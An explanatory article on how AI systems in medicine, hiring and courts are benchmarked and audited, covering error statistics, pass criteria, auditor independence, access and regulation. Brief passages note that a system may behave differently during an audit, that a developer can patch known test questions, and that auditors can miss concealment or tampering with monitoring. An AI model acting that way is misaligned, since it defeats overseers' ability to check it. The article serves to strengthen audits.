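# Benchmarking and auditing AI systems in health, hiring and criminal justice

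## What benchmarks and audits are, and the statistics they use

Hospitals, employers, courts and private individuals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help with decisions about health, work and liberty. Benchmarks and audits are two of the main ways to find out how often these systems go wrong, and for whom. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Both rely on a few statistics that medicine has used for decades and that are easy to misread.

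One such system is the chatbot that gives medical advice. KFF, a US health-policy research group, found in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a Pew Research Center report by Yam, found that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves or understand lab results, and that nearly all of them find the information helpful. Advice that people find helpful can still be wrong. A chatbot may tell someone with the early signs of a stroke to wait until Monday. Clinicians call this error under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. A chatbot may also send someone with a pulled muscle to the emergency department. Under-triage can harm the patient's health, while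 an unnecessary emergency visit takes up a day of the patient's time, may leave them with a bill, and uses hospital staff's time.

An employer with thousands of applications may use a tool to rank them and read only those near the top. If the tool ranks a capable applicant too low, the applicant loses a chance at the job and seldom learns why. The employer also loses a good worker, but is unlikely to notice because it never sees the work of the people it turned away. If the tool makes this mistake more often with women or older applicants, for example, it puts that whole group at a disadvantage.

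In some courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. A score that is too high can help keep someone in jail who would have done nothing wrong if released, and who may lose a job or a home while waiting. If the score is too low, it can help free someone who goes on to hurt somebody. Only the second mistake can be observed, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

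### Benchmark, audit and assurance

An AI benchmark is one or more datasets paired with a metric, whereas in older computing use a benchmark was a program that buyers ran on several machines to decide which one to buy. In the definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the datasets and metric together represent a task or a set of abilities, and a community of researchers adopts them as a shared basis for comparing methods. The metric counts successes and failures for each output, then summarises them over the whole dataset. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, still uses a shortened form of this definition.

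For the medical chatbot, a benchmark might consist of a thousand written patient questions, each with a reference answer that doctors have agreed on. Every chatbot gets the same questions, so a hospital can compare several of them quickly and cheaply. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that is particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. It adds that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. For example, a high score on the thousand questions doesn't show whether real patients would describe their symptoms as clearly as the question-writers did.

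*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between a product's actual behaviour and clearly articulated expectations, standards and claims. Some of those expectations come from law and some from the developer's own marketing. The US telecommunications agency NTIA wrote in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people who rely on the audit can act on it. An auditor may run a benchmark, but may also read documents, interview staff and go through records of past decisions.

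Much of what researchers publish as audits falls short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals. It concluded that they look more like evaluations than formal audits. Someone who hears that a vendor's system "has been audited" should therefore ask who examined it and against what criteria.

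Assurance is justified confidence that a system does what its developer claims in actual use. This is what hospitals, employers and courts ultimately want, and it is based on audits, trials, monitoring and other evidence. Some writers use the word for the work that produces this confidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow it from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's records and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. They treat an audit as one large element of assurance. It looks mainly at outcomes after a system is in use, while assurance covers the system's whole life and aims at improvement.

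In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step scale for confidence in an audit. They wrote it for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but the idea also applies to a hospital's AI supplier. At the lower steps, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the top step the auditor has checked enough to rule out significant deception as well as honest error. Brundage and colleagues say the two highest steps are not yet feasible.

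### Who does the auditing

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organisations in the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In an internal audit, a company's own team examines its product. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal audit found that it discriminated against women, a case that made headlines in 2018. Internal teams can see almost everything and are well placed to get faults fixed, but outsiders rarely learn what they find.

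In a commissioned audit, the company hires the auditor. Two vendors of candidate-screening tools, pymetrics and HireVue, commissioned audits with quite different aims. The pymetrics auditors examined the company's code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. HireVue's auditor, the consultancy ORCAA, assessed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Both vendors could then say that an outside firm had audited them, although the audits had little in common.

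An uninvited audit needs no contract with the company. In the best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score in 2016 that Northpointe sold to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than it did white defendants.

These arrangements are usually labelled first-, second- and third-party audits, but the labels are not used consistently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines a third-party auditor as one with no contract with the company. Raji and colleagues define it as an ostensibly independent body that someone has engaged to do the audit, and say that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. The pymetrics study drew an open letter of protest because the company promoted it as a "third-party audit" after paying for it, and several company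 employees were among the authors. There is also a trade-off between independence and access. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's statements may benefit from inside access but lack the credibility of someone with no stake in the answer, while outsiders often lack the access they need to assess the risk.

Algorithm auditors took their methods from older fields. Social scientists had long tested for discrimination with audit studies, in which they sent out matched applicants who differed only in a trait such as race. Financial auditing provided the model of an outside examiner who applies established standards. Clinical research contributed much of the statistical vocabulary and the practice of validating a prediction method on new patients before relying on it.

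### Counting the errors

Many of these systems give each person a probability and flag everyone at or above a cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual advice is a more extensive operation if that probability is 10% or more. Researchers tested the model on 894 women whose tumours they could later classify for certain.

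| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Four of the standard measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the system flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
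| False positive rate | Share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags (100% minus specificity) | 164 of 460, or 36% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 414 of 578, or 72% |

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate all describe people grouped by their true condition, which nobody knows when the decision is made. The surgeon knows only whether the patient was flagged, and for a flagged patient the useful figure is the positive predictive value. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the false positive rate is 36%, while 28% of the flags are wrong (164 of 578), and the gap is much wider when a condition is rare. ProPublica's finding concerned false positive rates. A score can have equal predictive value for two groups but different false positive rates, which is the root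 of a long dispute over fairness in court scores.

Choosing the cut-off means weighing one kind of harm against another. With a cut-off of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that treats a malignant tumour. The researchers consulted clinicians from different countries, who gave a range of cut-offs from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

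The same exchange rate shows whether the model is worth using. Compared with operating extensively on all 894 women, ADNEX spares 296 women a needless operation and misses 20 cancers. At nine needless operations to one missed cancer, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 116 needless operations, or about 13 for every 100 women, which can't be worked out from the 95% sensitivity alone.

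All these figures change with the cut-off, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of malignancy to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. ADNEX scored 0.91.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC. But no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off, and a surgeon who followed the model would advise even those at extreme risk against the extensive operation. The order may be enough for an employer who wants only a ranking, but a judge who reads "30% risk" needs that figure to be accurate.

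Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% will have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration than on the AUC. Its probabilities added up to roughly 350 malignant tumours, but there were actually 434.

Poor calibration can change how many people get treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using a validation study of two million British patients. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, though a buyer who chose on AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham. That model overestimated risk, so with the traditional cut-off of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged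 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

### The same test in a different population

One common cause of such overestimates is a move from a place where a disease is common to one where it is rarer. The move causes problems even for a yes-or-no test, as simple arithmetic shows.

If 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them are ill, the test flags 90 of the ill people. It also flags 10% of the 900 who are well, which is another 90, so half of the 180 people it flags are ill. If only ten of the 1,000 are ill, the test flags nine of them and 99 of the 990 who are well, so nine of the 108 people it flags are ill.

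| | 100 of 1,000 are ill | 10 of 1,000 are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 1 |
| Well people flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Well people not flagged | 810 | 891 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |

In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

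As *p* shrinks, false alarms from the large healthy group come to far outnumber the true ones. A developer could truthfully advertise the test as "90% accurate" in both populations, since it classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly in each. Accuracy is a poor guide when a condition is rare. In the second population, a rule that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the people who have the condition.

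The same arithmetic applies to the chatbot and the court. If half the cases in a benchmark are emergencies, a chatbot's warnings will be correct far more often there than among the general public, most of whom are asking about something minor. And if few released defendants commit a violent crime, most of those a score flags as dangerous may be people who would not commit one, even if the score distinguishes the two groups fairly well.

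The example simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed while the population changes. Introductory accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advise readers to treat the two as stable for practical purposes. But Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer, partly because the ill people there tend to have milder disease that is harder to detect.

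Suppose that in the second population sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 95%. The test then finds eight of the ten ill people instead of nine and raises about 50 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms are correct instead of 8%. Nobody can tell from the original study how large the shift will be, so somebody has to count the errors again in the new population.

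## Defining the system, the claim and the pass criteria

Before counting errors, an auditor has to define the system being examined, what its developer or deployer claims about it, and what result would count as a failure, because almost any result can pass if these are vague.

### The model, the product and the product in use

A hospital that offers its patients a triage chatbot could ask an auditor to examine the model, the product, or the product as the hospital uses it. The model is the trained system that produces the text, and it may also run inside dozens of other products. The product is what a company has built on the model by adding instructions, approved medical documents, safety filters and the screens that patients see. An audit of the product as the hospital uses it would include how patients describe their symptoms, whether a nurse reads the conversation, and what happens to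 someone the chatbot tells to call an ambulance.

A finding about one layer of the system does not carry over to the others, because each layer adds new ways to fail and sometimes to catch a failure. Suppose the model gives the right advice in 95% of emergencies when it gets a full description of the symptoms. If 80% of patients mention the symptom that matters, and the chatbot misses the emergency whenever they leave it out, the share who get the right advice falls to 76%. If 90% of the patients who get the right advice follow it, about 68% of people with an emergency both get the right advice and act on it, even though the 95% figure is correct for the model.

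A hospital may have few bad outcomes with a mediocre model because an experienced nurse reads every conversation and catches most of the mistakes before they harm patients. Another hospital that buys the same product so that it can employ fewer nurses can't expect the same results.

Small differences in use matter for hiring tools too. Two employers may run the same ranking software on the same 100 applicants, with one interviewing the top 50 and the other the top five. A capable applicant ranked 20th gets an interview from the first and a rejection from the second. An audit report has to name the software's version and settings, the cut-off and the organisation, or readers cannot tell whether the findings apply to the system they are assessing.

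### Turning a claim into a test

Nobody can test the claim that a chatbot is "safe for triage", because no result would contradict it. A testable claim specifies the users, the population, the task, the comparator (what the system is compared with), the error the deployer will tolerate, and the outcome that shows whether the system was right. The table shows one way to do this for three systems, using example numbers.

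| | Triage chatbot | Hiring tool | Court score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | "Safe for triage" | "Finds the best people" | "Predicts who is dangerous" |
| Users | Patients on their own phones, with no nurse present | Recruiters at one retailer, who interview the top fifth of the ranking | Judges at first bail hearings in one county |
| Population | Adults registered at one hospital's clinics who have a new symptom | Everyone who applies for the retailer's shop jobs in one year | Everyone booked into the county jail in one year |
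| Task | Advise emergency care, a doctor today, a routine appointment or self-care | Rank applicants from a CV and a questionnaire | Estimate the probability of an arrest for a violent offence before trial |
| Comparator | The hospital's nurse phone line | The same recruiters without the tool | The county's existing checklist |
| Tolerated error | Under-triage in at most 5% of emergencies, and emergency advice to at most 15% of people with minor complaints | At most one in 20 of the applicants below the cut-off would have passed an interview | Predicted and actual arrest rates differ by at most two percentage points in each risk band |
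| Outcome | The care that two doctors judge necessary, knowing what happened over the next week | A pass in an interview whose interviewers have not seen the ranking | A new arrest for a violent offence |

The chatbot needs limits on both under-triage and over-triage. With a limit on under-triage alone, a chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would pass. The comparator matters because a chatbot that misses 5% of emergencies is an improvement if the nurses on the phone line miss 10%, but worse if they miss 1%. For patients who have no phone line to call, the fair comparison may be with a web search or no advice.

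Choosing the outcome is often the hardest part. The retailer never sees the work of the people it turns away, but it can partly get around this by interviewing a random sample of the applicants whom the tool ranked too low to be interviewed, to estimate how many capable people it is losing. An interview result is still a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and so is an arrest. Some people commit violent offences without being caught, and the police arrest some who did nothing. The county can also check its score only on the people whom judges released.

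Somebody has to decide how much error to tolerate, because statistics can't settle that. Clinicians disagreed widely about the cut-off for the ADNEX tumour model, and a patient, a hospital manager and an insurer might disagree just as widely about how many missed emergencies are acceptable. The decision has to come before the results, because a hospital that has already signed a contract will be tempted to accept whatever error rate comes back.

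The pass rule must also allow for chance. Suppose the auditor tests the chatbot on 200 emergencies and it under-triages six, or 3%. That is below the 5% limit, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 1% to 6.4%. With 30 misses in 1,000 emergencies, the rate is again 3%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 4.3%. If the whole interval must lie below 5%, the chatbot fails the small test and passes the large one. If only one conversation in 100 concerns an emergency, the auditor needs about 100,000 conversations to find 1,000 emergencies, so the choice of rule largely determines the cost of the audit.

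### Audits of compliance, performance and management

A performance audit tests claims like these by measuring how often the system is right, and for whom. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation has met its legal or contractual duties, such as telling applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or commissioning the bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. A management audit examines how the organisation runs the system, including who is responsible for it, who approved its release, and how staff record and respond to complaints.

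A hiring tool can pass one kind of audit and fail another. An employer may send every notice the law requires but use software that ranks applicants no better than chance, while a start-up with no written procedures may have built an accurate tool. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Mökander, who found plenty of research on audits of management and on audits of the technology, but little connection between the two.

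People are most likely to mistake a management audit for evidence of performance when it ends in a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI. A company can hire an outside certification body to check that it meets these requirements. The standard requires the company to assess risks, plan how it will test its systems and keep improving its procedures, but lets the company choose the measures and acceptable error rates. Two developers with adequate procedures could therefore both be certified even if one's chatbot misses 2% of emergencies and the other's misses 20%.

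The certificate still has some value, because a developer that records complaints and assigns someone to investigate them should find faults sooner than one that does not. How much sooner is unclear. Even Kim and colleagues, whose method relies on the link between good process and good results, call that link a widely accepted premise that would take long-term studies to confirm. A hospital that receives such a certificate should check which products and departments it covers, and then ask for the test results.

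### Examining process and results together

Kim and colleagues designed their assurance framework to combine the two kinds of examination. The assessor first identifies the people involved with a system in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities it affects. The assessor interviews each of them about every stage of the system's life, from the initial decision to use AI, through data, modelling and testing, to monitoring after release, and uses a chart of responsibilities to decide which topics to question each person about more closely. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documentation.

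The assessor then grades the system with a maturity matrix, a table of four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic has one row for process and another for outcome. For example, one topic is whether the system fits the organisation's work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. To recommend improvements, the assessor uses the description of the next level up.

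These grades feed into one of four overall verdicts:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

A separate verdict for inadequate access is a good idea because it stops a company from passing because evidence is missing. But the matrix weights all its topics equally and is meant to suit any use of AI. It has no place for a rule that a triage chatbot fails if it misses more than 5% of emergencies, however well it does on everything else, so an auditor would have to add one.

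Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm. The firm had gone ahead with the project to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. They also interviewed seven people about a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of them wanted to know how the model affected the people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

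An accuracy test would have missed both problems. But the pilots did not test how well the framework judges accuracy, because Kim and colleagues collected no performance data, training data or documentation from either system. They also used the document-tagging interviews to help shape the matrix and then applied it to the same tool, so that pilot is a weak test. They interviewed no members of the affected communities, and one user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

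Six outside experts, three of them from large financial companies, heard a ten-minute presentation and mostly found the framework comprehensive and usable. One thought it was too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This objection may be the most serious, because a voluntary examination can only happen if the company agrees to it.

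### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes an examination compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the text adopted in 2024 names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It covers software that filters job applications, systems for triaging emergency patients, certain tools police use to assess the risk that someone will reoffend, and tools that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems can also be classed as high-risk through product-safety law, which covers many medical devices.

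Under *Article 43*, developers of high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and justice, assess their own compliance without an outside check. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for such work, must assess the developer's quality management and technical documentation. If the customer is a police force, a public supervisory authority does this instead. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves ineffective.

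Medical devices follow the assessment procedure in medical-device law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that this procedure applies even when a product also appears in Annex III. This would cover a triage system that counts as a medical device. Under the amendment, high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor if the product law allows self-assessment.

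None of these duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers do not yet have an official European standard for their systems' accuracy.

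### What American law requires

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that category. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must support a health professional, use medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the recommendations themselves. It must not analyse medical images or signals. A program that reads scans does not qualify, and neither does a triage chatbot that advises patients directly.

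Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on its intended use, not on whether it fails the test. Regulators infer that use largely from what the developer says about the chatbot, so the wording of a claim can determine whether anyone has to check it. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer then has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not establish that it will work in a particular hospital.

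Colorado has come closest to a general state law on AI decisions, but its 2024 act never took effect. Businesses criticised the act's risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

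The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then, and a draft was still open for comment in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to obey them, and asked for at least another twelve months.

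The Colorado act covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, health care, housing, credit and several other matters. It does not list bail or sentencing. An employer that turns someone down with the help of such a tool must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have authority to overturn it and must not simply default to the tool's output. Developers must give their customers a description of the tool's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. The act does not require anyone to commission an audit or measure an error rate.

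The act's main duties do not apply to medical devices under FDA oversight. Most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, including hospitals, are also exempt, except in their employment decisions. If a Colorado hospital used software to reject a nurse for a job and to send a patient home, it could owe the nurse an explanation but the patient only a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

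Colorado also gives employers a reason to compare how they use a tool with the developer's written claim about it. In a discrimination case under state law, a developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that buys software for scheduling interviews and uses it to choose whom to interview may therefore be the only party liable for any discrimination that results.

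## Securing an independent auditor and enough access

After a hospital, employer or court has decided which claim to test and what counts as passing, someone has to carry out the audit. Whether its conclusion is credible depends on who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and who could change the report.

### Choosing, paying and instructing the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor for hiring tools but lets the company hire that auditor. A fixed fee paid in advance removes the most obvious pressure on the auditor, who may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on the companies they examine. Until then, they would borrow rules from finance, where auditors disclose their financial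 ties, limit the consulting they sell to audit clients and wait for a set period before taking a job with a client. Finance rules also typically treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Auditors who specialise in the most advanced AI would struggle to stay below that limit, because so few companies build it.

Buyers can avoid part of the problem by choosing the auditor themselves. Ten hospitals considering the same chatbot could agree on an auditor, split the bill and refuse to sign a contract unless the developer cooperates with the audit.

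Whoever sets the scope of an audit can influence its result without altering the evidence. A developer might limit an audit of its chatbot to questions in fluent English, or submit its best product for inspection but not the version most customers use. An auditor therefore needs the right to choose the tests and to widen the scope when something looks wrong.

The company has good reasons to read the report before publication, since it may spot factual errors or trade secrets, but letting it suppress the report can mislead buyers. Suppose 20 vendors sell equally mediocre tools, and each commissions an audit that such a tool passes one time in five. If the vendors publish only the passes, buyers will see about four favourable reports and no unfavourable ones, even if every auditor was honest. The company and the auditor should therefore agree in the contract, before anyone knows the result,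 that the auditor may publish the report.

Few auditors are competent to judge every part of a system. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, the computer scientists who audited the hiring vendor pymetrics, explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they did not assess whether its games measure human abilities, or whether those abilities matter in a job, because this was beyond their expertise. ORCAA, which audited HireVue, likewise says in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it took the company's word on data security because that was not its field. HireVue also hired a psychologist, Richard Landers, to compare its assessments with the best practice of psychologists who specialise in work and hiring, according to the company's summary (2020). A hospital might need both a statistician and an emergency doctor, with a lead auditor who answers for the whole report.

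Auditors are rarely liable for mistakes in their audits. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the US think tank Brookings, gives the example of an auditor who clears a hiring tool that a court later finds discriminatory. The auditor would not share the vendor's liability unless their contract said so.

### The comparison with financial audit

Accountants work under stronger constraints. Professional standards limit their choices in an audit, and investors can sue them if they negligently miss a fraud. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight.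 These auditors would examine the data, the model and how an organisation uses it.

The comparison with financial auditing fails partly because the people harmed by a bad AI system have little influence over its auditor. When a company's accounts turn out to be false, investors lose money and blame the auditor, as they blamed Ernst & Young after $2 billion went missing at its client Wirecard. An applicant rejected by a faulty tool seldom finds out that the tool was at fault. Brookings notes that a company will not go bankrupt because its algorithm discriminates, so an auditor who missed the problem may keep the client and a good reputation.

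Accountants also have a clearer standard to audit against. They use agreed accounting rules to check a company's figures for a period that has already ended. There are no such rules for how many emergencies a chatbot may miss, and its developer may change the model a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that there is still no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

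### What each kind of access can show

An auditor of a triage chatbot could start with the public interface, typing in symptoms as a patient would, without the company's help. If the chatbot tells a user with stroke symptoms to wait until Monday, that one reply proves it can give dangerous advice. But a few dozen conversations cannot show how often it does so, and the auditor may not know which version of the model replied. Collecting more replies automatically can break a website's terms of service. Farley and Lansang quote an American auditor who called the law the biggest barrier to such work, and say this worry persisted even after courts narrowed the computer-crime statute behind it.

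With permission to send bulk queries, the auditor can run thousands of cases and calculate error rates. The auditor can also send pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age or sex, to see whether the advice changes. Computer scientists call this black-box access, because the auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least this much. The evidence comes from the system itself, the company reveals no code, and the auditor can repeat the same test on rival products.

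*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what these tests miss. Nobody can try every input, so the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000, for example, has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 10,000 random queries. A developer that learns the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if a customer can switch the filter off.

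**Outcome data** show whether the system was right about real people. A hospital can compare the chatbot's advice with each patient's diagnosis a week later, and a county can compare risk scores with later arrests. The auditor can then calculate sensitivity and calibration for each group. These records usually belong to the customer, so an auditor whose only contract is with the developer may never see them. Outcome data cannot show what would have happened if an employer had hired the people it rejected or a judge had released the people who were jailed. They also cannot show whether the developer chose the right outcome to predict. A well-known health algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were.

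**Documentation and logs** can reveal that choice of outcome, where the training data came from, which tests the developer ran, and which version was running on a given day. An auditor may also discover from them that the training data included a benchmark's questions, which would make a high score on that benchmark almost worthless. But documents cannot prove that staff did what the documents describe, and a company can leave out unfavorable ones.

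**Model internals** include the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. With these, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a question would most change the answer, and so find rare failures more efficiently than by guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to look for harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. An auditor cannot learn from internals how patients describe their symptoms or whether a nurse reads the conversation. Companies worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest arrangements that let auditors run any analysis without copying the model.

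**Staff interviews** can show where practice differs from the documents. A nurse may mention that the night shift ignores the chatbot's warnings, or an engineer may describe a fault that nobody recorded. But interviews cannot establish an error rate, and staff may not know about failures or may be afraid to discuss them.

Cen and Alur partly agree with Casper and colleagues. They accept that queries alone are sometimes not enough, but think auditors often do not need full access to the development process. They decide how much access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test that, like a trial, starts from a presumption. That presumption can determine the result. For example, the small test of 200 emergencies described earlier left it uncertain whether the chatbot's under-triage rate was below the 5% limit. On that evidence, a hospital that presumed the chatbot unsafe would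 fail it, and one that presumed it safe would pass it. Presuming a system unsafe also gives its developer a reason to hand over more data.

All these methods depend on the system behaving the same way during the audit as it does in ordinary use. It may not, so the auditor should compare test results with records of real use wherever possible.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Auditors in other fields offer either limited or reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has done enough work to say that the claim is correct in all important respects. The difference is easy to miss, because a statement like "We found no sign that the chatbot misses strokes" might mean that the auditor tried only 20 cases.

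Brundage and colleagues expand these two grades into their four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; bulk queries, some internal documents and interviews | Failures that standard tests expose; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
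| 2: moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs, incident records and interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sustained concealment |
| 3: high | Years; full model access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
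| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

They estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

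Brundage and colleagues had frontier AI developers in mind, whose risks include cyberattacks and model theft. Much of what the higher levels add, such as searching for hidden training runs, would therefore not help a hospital judge a triage chatbot.

Other parts transfer well. An employer can ask its auditor to state how confident they are and what they took on trust. The auditor can confirm that the version they tested is the one in use, and list the changes that would invalidate the conclusion, such as a new model or a looser filter. If a vendor refuses to provide records without a good reason, the auditor can count the refusal against the vendor, as financial auditors do.

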